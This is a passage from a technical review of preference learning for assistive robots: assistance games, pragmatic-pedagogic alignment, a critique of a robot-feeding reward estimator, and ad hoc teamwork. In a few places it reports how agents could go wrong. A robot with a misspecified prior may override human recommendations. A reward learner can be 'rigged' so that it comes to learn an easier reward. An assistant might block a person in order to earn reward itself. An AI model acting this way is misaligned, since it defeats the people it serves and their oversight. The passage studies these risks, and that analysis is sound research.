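Malik and colleagues found similar teaching in their cooking task. In one version, the person wants either a sandwich or soup, and only soup needs tomatoes. In the optimal solution, a person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting would waste time if the person were cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer that they want a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have reached for the tomatoes. The pair always made the right meal in this experiment, whereas robots that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

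These people were simulated, but Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with real people. They call it very preliminary, though it found some encouraging signs that people do teach robots this way. If they do, a feeding robot needs to account for it. A user who only slightly dislikes a fast spoon may jerk their head back to teach the robot to slow down, and a robot that treats this as an ordinary reaction will overestimate how much the user dislikes the speed.

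### An incomplete objective or an unknown one

The robot in the two-reward model has an incomplete objective, while the robot in the assistance game is built to serve an objective it doesn't know. Both can learn what a user minds, but only the assistance-game robot is rewarded for avoiding it.

There are good reasons to use the two-reward model to describe robots that people actually train. PPO needs a numerical reward at every step, and engineers can compute one for food delivered far more easily than for a particular person's comfort. The robot's owner may also want something different from its user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, because a designer who knew the right reward could program it. This holds if the designer wants to serve the user, but a care home that wants meals to end quickly might choose the task reward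 even if it knew every resident's weights.

The assistance game better describes what most designers of assistive robots are trying to build. Designers can train such a robot without knowing a real user's weights by drawing weights at random for each simulated person, using them to compute the reward, and leaving them out of the robot's observations. The scratching robot from He and colleagues learned this way, with a hidden itch in place of hidden weights. In an assistance game, a robot also has a reason to slow down when it is unsure or spend time finding out what someone likes.

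However, the models are more similar than they look. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that once the robot can learn nothing more, its best policy maximizes reward for the average θ under its belief (Theorem 2). At p = 0.5, the average weights are 5.05 for a spill and 0.2525 for excess force, which again give fast delivery a value of about 93.4. The robot then acts as if it had a fixed reward with these average weights, and the misalignment is the difference between that reward and the user's. Learning can reduce the difference for any preference in Θ, but not for one that Θ omits, such as a dislike of hot food.

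*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) connects the two models by treating the designer's incomplete reward as evidence about the true one. The robot assumes that the designer chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. In the paper's example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a pot of gold and for keeping to dirt paths, but tests it only where there is no lava. Because the reward omits lava, a robot that takes it literally drives through lava, while one that treats it as evidence remains uncertain about lava's true reward. Similarly, a feeding robot that treats its reward as evidence would be uncertain about hot soup if engineers had tested that reward only with cold rice.

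### Agreeing on what an action means

The optimal solution to a CIRL game assumes that the person and the robot share the prior P_0 and agree on their policies before the person learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both agents to follow such a plan is "clearly infeasible in reality". Without one, the robot needs a belief about the person's preferences, the person needs a belief about the robot's belief, and so on without end.

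Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replace the agreement with a model of how people teach. The person sees the robot's action a_R and chooses a_H with a probability that rises with its value to the team:

π_H(a_H | s, b_R, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; θ))

Here b_R is the robot's belief, Q is the value of the two actions if both continue in this way, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. The robot uses the same formula to interpret the action:

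b_R′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b_R, a_R; θ) · b_R(θ)

Since Q depends on how the robot will interpret the human's action, the planner has to find a policy and an interpretation that are consistent with each other. The human is then pedagogic, choosing informative actions, and the robot is pragmatic, expecting the human to do so.

The table gives success rates for a simulated cooking task with four recipes.

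| Human's rationality | Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | Pragmatic-pedagogic solution |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

This removes the need for a perfectly rational person but only partly solves the coordination problem. A person with a red and a blue button could press red to ask for the red object, but the person and robot could also consistently use the red button to mean the blue object. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, and Fisac and colleagues leave open how a robot should do the same.

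*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* starts from what the person would do alone and uses it to select a convention. In one example, two blocks are already in place, and the person adds a block before the robot adds one. One goal requires both new blocks at the side, and the other requires one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants both at the side, but the robot gives this goal a probability b of less than 1/3. The person places a block at the side, which fits both goals. Someone with the other goal would place the first block there only half the time, so a robot that assumes the person acts alone raises its probability for the person's goal to at most 2b/(1 + b). This is still below 1/2 (0.46 if b is 0.3), so the robot puts the last block on top. Placing the first block on top would also rule out the structure the person wants, so they cannot get it with either move.

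A pragmatic robot reasons one round further. It infers that a block placed at the side means both belong at the side, because a person who wanted a block on top would have removed all doubt by placing it there. The paper proves that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal solution if every goal has its own signalling actions and using them does not reduce the team's reward. Checking these conditions and finding the solution takes time proportional to |Θ| · |A_H| · |A_R|. The result does not apply to five kinds of user who can only lean in or hold back, because two movements cannot give each of five goals its own signal.

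A pragmatic robot may also misread someone who is not trying to teach it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* argues that such a robot still responds more strongly to what people do, which gives them more control over the result. This argument is reasonable when the alternative is a robot that nobody can correct, but it is weaker in feeding, where a person may lean back because of a tremor.

These models also assume that both sides can compute the robot's belief, which a real person cannot see. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) has the simulated human estimate it instead. The human keeps 100 guesses about what the robot believes, gives more weight to those that fit the robot's actions, and uses them to choose what to teach. In a cooking task, the estimate took longer to match the robot's belief when the human acted more randomly,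 which a lower β represents. It took about 80 steps with β = 10, 140 with β = 5 and 260 with β = 1, and the two never matched with β = 0.5.

A match did not guarantee that the robot had learned the right preference. The robot's final belief in the true preference was higher with β = 5 than with β = 10, and Li and colleagues suggest that very rational humans produce fewer teaching actions. Each step is a choice of ingredient, so even 80 steps would be a long time for a real person to spend correcting a robot.

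### When the true preferences are not among the candidates

Suppose the robot considers only careful and undemanding users, but it is feeding the user who dislikes force above all. Leaning back does not reduce the force in this example, so this user leans back with probability only 0.1. They will probably stay still twice, and the robot will then be 95% sure that they are undemanding and switch to fast delivery. The user loses 29 points as a result, but would have lost none if the robot had learned nothing and stayed gentle.

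*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) makes the same point more generally. If the robot's set of possible rewards or its prior is wrong, its belief may never approach the truth, and it can reduce the human's reward by departing from what the human recommends.

The robot can also be wrong about what the person was able to do. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they cannot see the cheaper and fuller one. The robot thinks they could see both, so it concludes that they like flashy packaging and paying more. In the worst case, this kind of mistake moves the robot's belief strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. The same thing happens to a careful user who cannot lean back if the robot thinks they can. They stay still twice, the robot takes this as approval, and they lose 11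 points.

A wider set of candidates helps with the first problem. If the robot initially considers all three kinds of user equally likely and sees the person stay still twice, fast delivery has an expected value of about 84.5, so the robot remains gentle. But an undemanding user also gets gentle delivery, because the robot cannot use this test to distinguish them from someone who dislikes force.

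No designer can list everything a person might want, and people change their minds. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu et al., 2025) therefore replaces the fixed θ with a set of ordinary-language goals that can grow and shrink. Someone who asks for cake ingredients may later specify a vanilla cake for 12, and then no dairy. During the conversation, a language model proposes goals, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest by comparing them in pairs.

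The pairwise method is far more reliable at recognizing the right goal than at generating it. In an isolated test on 30 multiple-choice questions, it always ranked the correct answer first when that answer was guaranteed to be among 20 candidates. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, accuracy fell to about 33%, no better than answering the question directly. Ma and colleagues also found that at least one version of their system matched or beat systems without explicit goals in simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, at a somewhat higher cost. They do not claim that the system is optimal.

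Another objection is that some preferences are incomplete. A user may have no view on whether a clean shirt matters more than a relaxed neck. With fixed weights w, any two meals are either equally good or one is better, so the model cannot represent incomplete preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person who must choose between options they cannot compare will look irrational to the robot, because they may choose differently each time. They also prove that when people are not fully rational, a robot will remain under human supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about their preferences.

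They propose dropping the assumption that people can rank everything. For feeding, the robot could use several sets of weights instead of one, and treat one meal as better than another only if it scores higher under every set. The robot would then have no single number to maximize, and it would need another rule or an instruction from the user when the sets rank two meals differently.

### Solving larger assistance games

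Solving even the easier POMDP is PSPACE-complete, so exact planning remains limited to small games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who learn over many rounds and start without a common language. In each round, the human sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. Preferences may change between rounds, but not in response to what the agents do.

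The human's algorithm plans for both agents and follows its own half of the plan. It changes the plan rarely, so the assistant has time to learn the other half by trial and error. Over T rounds, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round tends to zero. If the two first agree on how to translate sequences of human actions into assistant policies, the total shortfall grows only as √T. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 1 − 1/e with a similar shortfall unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

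This result has limited application to feeding because it assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round, as if the user rated each mouthful, and that the human follows the algorithm. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have shown that two learners can reach a good arrangement efficiently, but an ordinary user will not behave like one of those learners.

The other approach is to fix a realistic model of the person and train the robot to work with it. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes this as a response to the unrealistic assumption that people follow optimal joint policies. Once the person's policy is fixed, the robot again faces a POMDP. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to solve a much larger game, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in *Minecraft* without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses.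 Each correct change to a block earns both agents 1 point, and each incorrect change loses them 1.

PPO, the usual method for training robots that feed people, failed to train a useful house-building assistant. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then tried rewarding it only for its own blocks, which raised its share of the house to just 3.5%. They warn that this reward differs from the human's and could lead an assistant to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

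Their own algorithm trains a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, and uses these predictions to search through possible moves. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158. For the version tested with real people, the human model combined planning with recordings of five people building houses. Participants rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone.

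Participants were impressed that the assistant learned from corrections. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed others like them. Breaking a block is a clear signal that takes little effort, and the assistant can undo the mistake. A person being fed has fewer ways to send such a signal, and can react to excess force only after feeling it.

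## Estimating a person's preferences from behaviour during training

A designer can train an assistance-game robot in simulation on the person's true reward while hiding the reward's weights from the robot. Qin and colleagues assume that the robot's reward cannot include the person's true preferences, even during training. Their robot starts with only the task reward, and the training program adds an estimate of r_pref inferred from how the robot and a simulated person behave together.

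The simulated person is a second policy that learns from the true r_H, with weights that the experimenters chose.

### One round of training

The method has two components besides the usual policies. An anticipation module predicts the person's movements, and a utility module estimates their preference weights. Training repeats these steps:

1. The robot and the simulated person run a batch of episodes. At each step, the anticipation module predicts the person's next joint positions, and the robot acts on its own observation plus this prediction.
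2. The program computes the person's reward r_H from the true weights w, and the robot's reward from the current estimate ŵ.
3. Every few rounds, the program retrains the anticipation module on the stored episodes. It also samples new preference weights that fit those episodes and merges them with earlier estimates.
4. PPO updates the robot's policy on r_R and the person's policy on r_H.

The robot's reward is now

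r_R(ξ) = r_task + φ_pref(ξ; ŵ).

The anticipation module takes the recent joint positions of both agents and predicts the person's positions over the next k steps. Training minimizes the squared error between the predicted and actual positions. k is ten (one second) for the first 50 steps of an episode, eight until step 100, and five after that. Qin and colleagues reason that knowing where the head will be helps at first, when the arm has to cover a long distance, but that only small immediate corrections matter near the mouth.

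This module could help even a robot whose reward does not depend on anyone's preferences. The robot's policy otherwise uses only the current observation, so the prediction gives it a short memory. For example, a predictor can learn to use several past readings of a trembling head to estimate the position the person is aiming for.

The module may also give the robot extra information, because the published pseudocode takes the person's joint positions from the person's observation, o_H, instead of the robot's. This matters little in feeding, where the robot already observes the head's position and orientation. A real robot would have to estimate the joint positions. Erickson and colleagues note that this is possible with a single camera image or, for someone in bed, a pressure-sensing mat.

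### From behaviour to weights

The utility module builds on a standard rule for learning from demonstrations, which Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, use for people who steer a robot arm by remote control. They assume that people usually demonstrate what they want but make mistakes:

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(β w · Φ(ξ))

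Φ(ξ) lists the totals of each feature over the trajectory, and β measures how reliable the person is. If β is 1, a trajectory that is worth one point more to the person is about 2.7 times as likely. Before any demonstrations, every w in the unit ball (the weights whose squares add up to at most 1) is equally probable. After n demonstrations, Palan and colleagues give the distribution as

P(w | ξ_1, …, ξ_n) ∝ exp(β w · [Φ(ξ_1) + … + Φ(ξ_n)]).

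Qin and colleagues adopt this approach but use episodes from training instead of demonstrations. However, the right-hand side of their equation 8 is the exponential of the summed features, without w. Read literally, it gives every candidate ŵ the same probability, so the episodes would provide no information. Their sampling formula does include the weights, but it puts the weighted features inside a logarithm together with exponentials of the weights, so it is not the logarithm of the rule above. One would need to check the code to know which distribution the experiments used.

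The program samples from the distribution by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through possible weights w. At each step, the program proposes a candidate near the current one. It moves there if the new candidate is more probable, and otherwise moves there only some of the time. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its probability, so the program doesn't have to compute the probability of every possible w.

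Palan and colleagues use demonstrations only for a rough first estimate of the reward weights. They then refine it by asking the person which of two trajectories is better, over a series of pairs. A later version of their work, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), says that demonstrations are informative but imprecise and may not cover every part of the reward. In the 2019 study, 15 people used the two-stage method to train a real robot arm, in about 30 minutes each. They rated it better at learning what they wanted than a method that used only demonstrations.

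Qin and colleagues leave out the questions and present this as an advantage. It does save effort. *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning* (2024), which uses nearly the same list of preference costs, needed 5,000 comparisons for each task and type of user, which a program answered in place of a person. But without questions, the final estimate has to come from the rough first stage.

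### The size of the weights

The unit ball causes a problem in the feeding model that it did not cause for Palan and colleagues. Their whole reward is w · Φ(ξ), so doubling all the weights does not change which trajectory is best. The feeding model also has a task reward of fixed size, so the size of the weights matters.

The careful user from the earlier examples has a weight of 10 for a spill and 0.5 for excess force. Scaled down to fit in the unit ball, these weights become about 1 and 0.05. The robot would then value fast delivery at 98.7 and gentle delivery at 98, so it would still choose fast delivery and the user would still lose 11 points. The user who dislikes spills would lose 8 points in the same way. The user who dislikes force would get gentle delivery because six units of force would subtract almost 6 points even with the reduced weights. Rescaling the estimate before adding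 it to the task reward would avoid the problem, but the robot would need some way to learn the right scale.

### Merging estimates and delaying the preference term

Each new batch of episodes gives a noisy estimate, so the program keeps part of the old one. If m is the merge ratio, the description suggests the rule

P_new(w) = (1 − m) · P_batch(w) + m · P_old(w).

The printed equation instead merges the current batch's term with itself, which would have no effect. Under the rule above with m = 0.3, an early estimate's weight falls to about 0.2% after five more updates, so mistakes from the start of training would fade quickly.

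A gate also holds back the preference term until the robot succeeds at the task often enough. If η is the latest success rate, the robot's reward becomes

r_R(ξ) = r_task + g(η) · φ_pref(ξ; ŵ),

where g stays at zero until η is high enough and then depends on η. Qin and colleagues do not specify the threshold or the form of g.

They explain that the robot should learn to complete the task first and satisfy preferences second. Early in training, almost any attempt to bring a spoon to someone's mouth risks spilling food or hitting them, so a robot that already received the penalties might learn to keep its distance. The assistant that PPO trained in *Minecraft* learned to build almost nothing for a similar reason. The gate also keeps the least reliable estimates of w out of the reward, but it may give the person's preferences little or no weight in tasks that the robot rarely completes.

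### Results in simulation

Qin and colleagues tested the method in Assistive Gym on feeding, drinking and bed bathing (wiping a person's arm with a cloth). In the main comparison, a Sawyer robot feeds four kinds of simulated user, and the table gives averages over all four. TD3 is another reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method | Human reward | Spill penalty | Off-target force penalty | High-force penalty | Success |
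|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, shared reward | 115.992 | −0.406 | −0.756 | −2.102 | 100% |
| PPO, task reward only | 109.063 | −2.668 | −1.421 | −4.645 | 98.8% |
| TD3, task reward only | 87.069 | −2.341 | −2.149 | −12.146 | 90% |
| Full method | 118.656 | −0.654 | −0.470 | −0.319 | 100% |

The first two rows show the effect of the misalignment. When PPO trained the robot on the task reward instead of the shared reward, the person lost 6.9 points, or about 6%, mostly because of higher penalties. A fourth algorithm, MADDPG, which was designed for several agents, succeeded in only 2.5% of meals, so it is not a useful comparison.

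The other tasks show larger gains over PPO with the task reward. The penalties here are the sum of the three kinds. Feeding scores are lower than those above because these figures come from a separate evaluation.

| Task | Human reward, PPO | Human reward, full method | Penalties, PPO | Penalties, full method | Success, PPO | Success, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 99.3 | 108.1 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 95% | 100% |
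| Bed bathing | 123.6 | 148.6 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 15% | 60% |
| Drinking | 344.2 | 415.4 | 56.0 | 17.2 | 90% | 100% |

If the penalties are the weighted terms in the human's reward, as their description suggests, we can separate gains in comfort from gains in task performance. In feeding, 8.3 of the 8.8 points gained came from lower penalties. In bed bathing, 21.6 of the 25 points came from better task performance. The gain in drinking was split fairly evenly between the two.

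The method also raised human reward in feeding on all four robots, from 84.2 to 111.1 on the Jaco, 88.9 to 92.0 on the PR2, 104.8 to 115.4 on the Baxter and 99.3 to 108.1 on the Sawyer. The Sawyer figures repeat those in the feeding row above, so they are not additional evidence.

The shared-reward baseline is reported only for feeding. For the other two tasks, the nearest comparison is with Erickson and colleagues, whose Sawyer robot, trained on a shared reward, scored 166.2 in bed bathing and 464.0 in drinking. Both scores are higher than the full method's, but they come from the default weights and the best of three training runs. The comparison is therefore loose, and it provides no evidence that the method matches a shared reward outside feeding.

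### Which part of the method helped

In feeding, the full method scored 2.7 points more than PPO with the shared reward. The shared-reward robot had no anticipation module, so this difference does not show that estimating the person's preferences works better than using the real ones. The table shows the average human reward for each combination tested.

| Robot's reward | Without anticipation | With anticipation |
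|---|---|---|
| Task only | 109.063 | 118.211 |
| Task plus estimated preferences | not tested | 118.656 |
| Task plus true preferences | 115.992 | not tested |

We cannot tell how much of the misalignment the utility module removed without comparing the estimate with the true preferences in the right-hand column.

The right-hand column shows that the anticipation module produced about 95% of the gain in human reward over PPO (9.148 of 9.593 points), while the robot's reward was still the task reward alone. The utility module added the other 0.445 points, a small difference given the likely number of trials. The success rates fit 20 test meals per user, or 80 in total. The full method had a success rate of 100%, and the version without the utility module had 98.8%, which would be 79 successes. If the one failed meal earned nothing, it alone lowered that version's average by about 1.5 points,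 more than three times the difference between the two versions.

The utility module had a clearer effect on how the robot fed people. It reduced the spill penalty from 2.901 to 0.654 and the high-force penalty from 4.642 to 0.319. Yet the average user's total reward hardly rose, so the task reward must have fallen by nearly as much as the penalties did. A robot that starts to account for comfort should make this kind of trade.

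The high-force figures are uncertain. The penalty for PPO with the task reward is −4.645 in the main comparison but −18.581 in the ablation, the experiment that removes one module at a time, although the other figures for PPO are identical. The ablation figure is four times the other, and there were four kinds of user, so it is probably a sum over them that should have been an average. If the −4.642 for the version without the utility module is also a sum, its average is about −1.16. The anticipation module would then have caused most of the reduction in high force, and the utility module a smaller part.

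None of the tables shows how much scores vary by chance across training runs, but the test of the merge ratio suggests that they vary considerably. Human reward in feeding was 103.7 with a ratio of 0, 111.0 with 0.1, 108.1 with 0.3 and 113.7 with 0.5. Either the method is very sensitive to this ratio, or chance alone can move the score by several points. In both cases, an effect of 0.445 points is too small to interpret.

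According to the preprint's abstract, "user satisfaction" improved significantly, but no real users took part. In the abstract of the journal version, Qin and colleagues claim improved preference alignment "in simulated environments", which fits the evidence better.

### Knowing which features matter

The utility module estimates weights for exactly the three features that make up the simulated person's preferences, so the robot only has to learn how much each one matters. Palan and colleagues also assume that the features are known. A harder test would be to give the simulated person a fourth dislike, such as fast movements near the face, and leave it out of the utility module.

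The weights may matter less in these experiments than their name, the "human utility function", implies. All the simulated users want fewer spills and less force, so a robot that received the same moderate penalties for everyone would also have become gentler, without inferring their preferences. The published results don't compare the utility module with fixed default weights or report how close ŵ came to w, either of which would show whether the inference helps.

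Users with opposite preferences would make the comparison more informative. Assistax already includes preferred ranges of force and speed, and Hinckeldey and colleagues set the preference reward at 40% to 50% of a team's maximum reward per step. In the feeding experiment above, PPO's penalties were only about 7% of its task reward. To use Assistax for this comparison, researchers would first have to remove the preferences from the robot's observations.

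### When the robot causes the spills

When people steer a robot arm themselves, as in the study by Palan and colleagues, the arm's movements reflect their choices, apart from their mistakes. In robot-assisted feeding, however, the person moves only their head, and most spills and excess force depend on the robot. If the utility module treats a whole episode as a demonstration of what the person wants, it may wrongly infer that the person tolerates the spills and excess force caused by the robot's clumsiness. Qin and colleagues do not report this problem, which is an inference from the rule they say they follow.

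Suppose a clumsy robot spills one particle per meal if the user leans in carefully and three if they don't. The user leans in carefully at all ten meals, so ten particles fall. With β = 1, the rule for demonstrations gives a likelihood proportional to exp(−10) for a user with a spill weight of 1 and exp(−1) for a user with a weight of 0.1, so it favours the more tolerant user by about 8,100 to 1.

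The person's choices support the opposite conclusion. At each meal, they chose one spill over three. A user with a weight of 1 would make this choice with probability 0.88, and a user with a weight of 0.1 with probability 0.55. Over ten meals, the evidence favours the user with the higher weight, who minds spills more, by about 111 to 1.

The two calculations differ because probabilities have to add up to 1. The formula exp(β w · Φ(ξ)) becomes a probability only after we divide it by its total over all possible trajectories, and this total depends on w. Palan and colleagues leave the total out when they compute the distribution of w. When every feature is a cost, no behaviour can be evidence under this shortened rule that a person minds spills, because a spill always lowers the probability of a high weight and a clean meal leaves it unchanged. The questions that Palan and colleagues ask avoid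 this problem, since the total covers only the trajectories on offer and is easy to compute. Penalties fell in the feeding experiments, which suggests that the utility module's code does not apply the shortened rule in exactly this form.

One solution is to infer the person's preferences only from their own actions, given what the robot was doing. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) does this for a robot that commits to a policy before each episode. The person knows this policy and, as in the model by Fisac and colleagues, chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. Any spill that happens whatever the person does lowers the value of every available action equally. Because the probabilities of these actions must add up to 1, the spill leaves them unchanged.

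*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of learning to two agents with different rewards, as in the feeding model, although both agents see the full state. The method adjusts the estimated weights according to the difference between the observed features and those expected under the current estimate. If a clumsy robot makes one spill unavoidable, the expected features already include that spill, so it doesn't change the weights.

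Old behaviour can be a very misleading guide to a person's reward. In a simulated navigation task with a robot and a person, one version of the robot learned from behaviour that the person had shown while the robot followed its initial, untrained reward. This robot's return was −101.5 (± 21.2), compared with −21.1 (± 1.9) for the method that kept collecting new behaviour and −20.2 (± 3.3) for agents that knew both rewards. The person also did much worse, with a return of −41.4 instead of −13.2. Unlike the feeding robot, this robot uses its estimate of the person's reward only to predict the person's behaviour and continues to maximize its own reward.

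### Whether training corrects the estimate

Qin and colleagues argue that the estimates improve as training continues. Behaviour varies widely at first and later narrows to a few patterns, so the estimated weights become less uncertain. This argument is reasonable for random variation, and the gate and the merging rule both reduce the influence of early episodes.

But consistent behaviour can also make the estimate more certain without making it more accurate. If the robot settles into a movement that spills one particle at every meal, for example, each new episode repeats the same misleading evidence. The argument therefore works only if the robot stops making such mistakes before its estimate matters. That is plausible in feeding, where nearly every meal succeeds, but less so in bed bathing, where the trained robot still fails 40% of the time.

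The robot also learns less about the person's preferences when its own behaviour is settled. Kleine Büning and colleagues tested this with a simulated maze in which a helper unlocks doors and a partner moves a cart towards rewards that only the partner can locate. The helper's estimate of the rewards improved over more episodes even when it kept the same policy, but it learned much more when it changed its policy between episodes and so created new mazes. They also prove that if the helper can create any environment and the partner responds optimally, a single well-chosen policy reveals everything about the reward except its scale and an added constant. A feeding robot has far less control over its surroundings, but it could deliberately vary its speed or angle of approach.

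The estimate and the robot's behaviour can also reinforce each other. If spills lower the estimated weight on spills, the robot has less reason to avoid them, and further spills lower the weight again. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's policy affects which reward function it can expect to learn. In their example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. The mother would say banker and the father doctor. A child who knows this can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, and does best by asking the mother because banking is easier to succeed in.

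By this definition, a utility module that attributes the robot's spills to the person is riggable. The robot has little incentive to exploit this, since each PPO update treats the current ŵ as fixed and does not account for how spills will change later estimates. The estimated weights can still drift by accident. A robot that planned across many updates would have an incentive to rig the estimate, because a person who appears to mind nothing is easier to satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues show that a learning process is never riggable if it only learns facts that the agent cannot change. A person's weights meet this condition if they stay fixed during training, so a robot that correctly accounts for its own part in each spill could not expect to make the person seem more tolerant by spilling more.

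## Adapting to people the robot has not met

In training, a simulator gives the robot a reward at every step and the same partner for as many meals as it needs. Qin and colleagues' estimator relies on both, because it infers preference weights from many batches of episodes with a simulated user. A new person has weights the robot does not know, provides no reward signal, and will not sit through thousands of clumsy meals while the robot learns. The robot therefore needs a policy that already suits strangers, or one that adjusts to them within minutes.

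### Teamwork without prior coordination

Researchers call this problem ad hoc teamwork. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho et al., 2022) defines it as designing agents that can work with new teammates without arranging beforehand how to coordinate. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken and the formal definition to Stone and colleagues. According to *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023), early work assumed that the agent knew how its teammates would behave, and later work gradually dropped this assumption.

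*Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (2024) describes two common methods. In the first, the agent has a list of possible teammate types and estimates the probability of each from the teammate's actions, as the robot in the assistance game did with careful and undemanding users. In the second, the agent compares its current observations with past experience and repeats what worked before.

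The usual experiment divides simulated people into a training set and a test set. Their policies stay fixed while the robot learns the policy that does best on average with the training set:

π_R* = the policy π_R that maximizes the average of J(π_H, π_R) over every π_H in the training set

The robot's score is the average of J(π_H, π_R*) over the test set. The coordination gap is the drop from one average to the other.

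Here J is normally the return of the whole team, which shares one reward. In the two-reward model, the designer has to choose between J_R and J_H. Training on J_R teaches the robot to finish the task with strangers, whether or not they like how it does so, while training on each person's J_H teaches it to give strangers what they want, as far as it can tell what that is.

### Simulated partners who never make the robot wait

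The robot can learn only from the variety in its training set, and a shared reward tends to remove that variety. In *When Will You Hand It Over?*, Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026) found this with a simulated humanoid robot that takes a half-kilogram parcel from a partner's hand. The partner is a second learned policy, and PPO updated the two in turn. A handover succeeds if the robot ends up holding the parcel alone for half a second, without dropping it, letting it slip far or hitting the partner's hand hard.

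Robots from two training runs succeeded in 95% and about 90% of handovers with their own partners, but each succeeded in only 30.5% with scripted partners they had never met.

The main cause was timing. Any delay reduces the pair's reward, so the learned partner always starts offering the parcel immediately, and the robot learns to grasp at one fixed moment. When Khoshnazar and colleagues made a robot's own partner start one second late and changed nothing else, success fell to 6% in one run and 33.5% in the other. In the first of these runs, the robot typically met the late parcel 30 cm from where the partner meant to offer it, with the robot's hand already 42% closed.

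In this experiment, the partner's reward is the robot's reward minus four penalties, for carrying the parcel, releasing it too early, moving unnaturally and changing its actions abruptly, so it has the form r_H = r_R + r_pref. But none of these penalties gives the partner a reason to wait, and the penalty for carrying gives it another reason to hurry. A difference in rewards produces varied partners only if it varies from one partner to the next.

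Training with a pool of up to eight earlier versions of the partner did not help either, since they all had the same timing. The remedy was to hold the partner's hand still for a random time of up to one second at the start of each episode. The robot does not observe the length of this wait, and the partner receives no penalty for it. The table gives success rates for both runs after 300 more updates.

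| Partner | Before | More training, no delay | More training, hidden delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own partner, one second late | 6% / 33.5% | 28% / 33.5% | 93.5% / 89% |
| Scripted partners | 30.5% / 30.5% | 35% / 41% | 80.5% / 80% |
| Scripted partners who start later than any delay in training | 23.5% / 11% | not tested | 77% / 55.5% |

The robots also became gentler. The share of handovers with more than 20 newtons of contact force between robot and partner fell from 10.7% to 1.9% in one run and from 7.9% to 2.5% in the other. But every robot failed more than 95% of the time with a scripted partner who permanently withdraws if the parcel moves more than 3 cm before they let go. All the partners were simulated, and there were only two runs.

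People being fed are often late for the next bite because they are still chewing or talking. Co-optimisation in Assistive Gym gives the simulated person no reason to do either, and Hinckeldey and colleagues note that each robot is tested only with the partner it trained with. The 99% feeding success rate that Erickson and colleagues report may therefore be a poor predictor of how well the same robot would feed a stranger.

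### Training with partners who want different things

A random delay works when the designer knows which behaviour to vary. Yu and colleagues vary what the partner wants instead, and let the behaviour follow from that. Their method, hidden-utility self-play, uses the game described earlier in which only the partner sees the hidden reward. It builds a pool of partners for Overcooked in three steps:

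1. The program draws a weight for each game event from a short list. In the kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, for example, picking up a tomato is worth 0, 10 or 20 points to the partner, and putting an onion in the pot is worth −10, 0 or 10. It does this 36 times.
2. For each set of weights, it trains a partner on the hidden reward together with an assistant on the task reward.
3. It counts how often each event happens in each partner's games and keeps 18 partners, adding one at a time so that the counts in the group differ as much as possible.

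Yu and colleagues add 18 partners trained on the official score, taken from different stages of training so that their skill varies. This brings the pool to 36, and the final assistant learns by playing with randomly chosen members.

The filter in the last step matters because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. Without the filter, the pool grew to 54 partners, but the assistant's average score with models of human players fell from about 107 to about 84 in the most complex of the three onion-only kitchens.

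This 2023 work got its strongest result in the kitchen where assistants used to spoil tomato soup with onions. With a scripted partner who only puts tomatoes in the pot, the new assistant scored 277.9. Three assistants trained with equally large pools of partners who all pursued the official score got between 15.6 and 23.3. The gap was much smaller with a scripted partner who also delivers soup, where the new assistant scored 234.6 and the other three scored 165 to 180.

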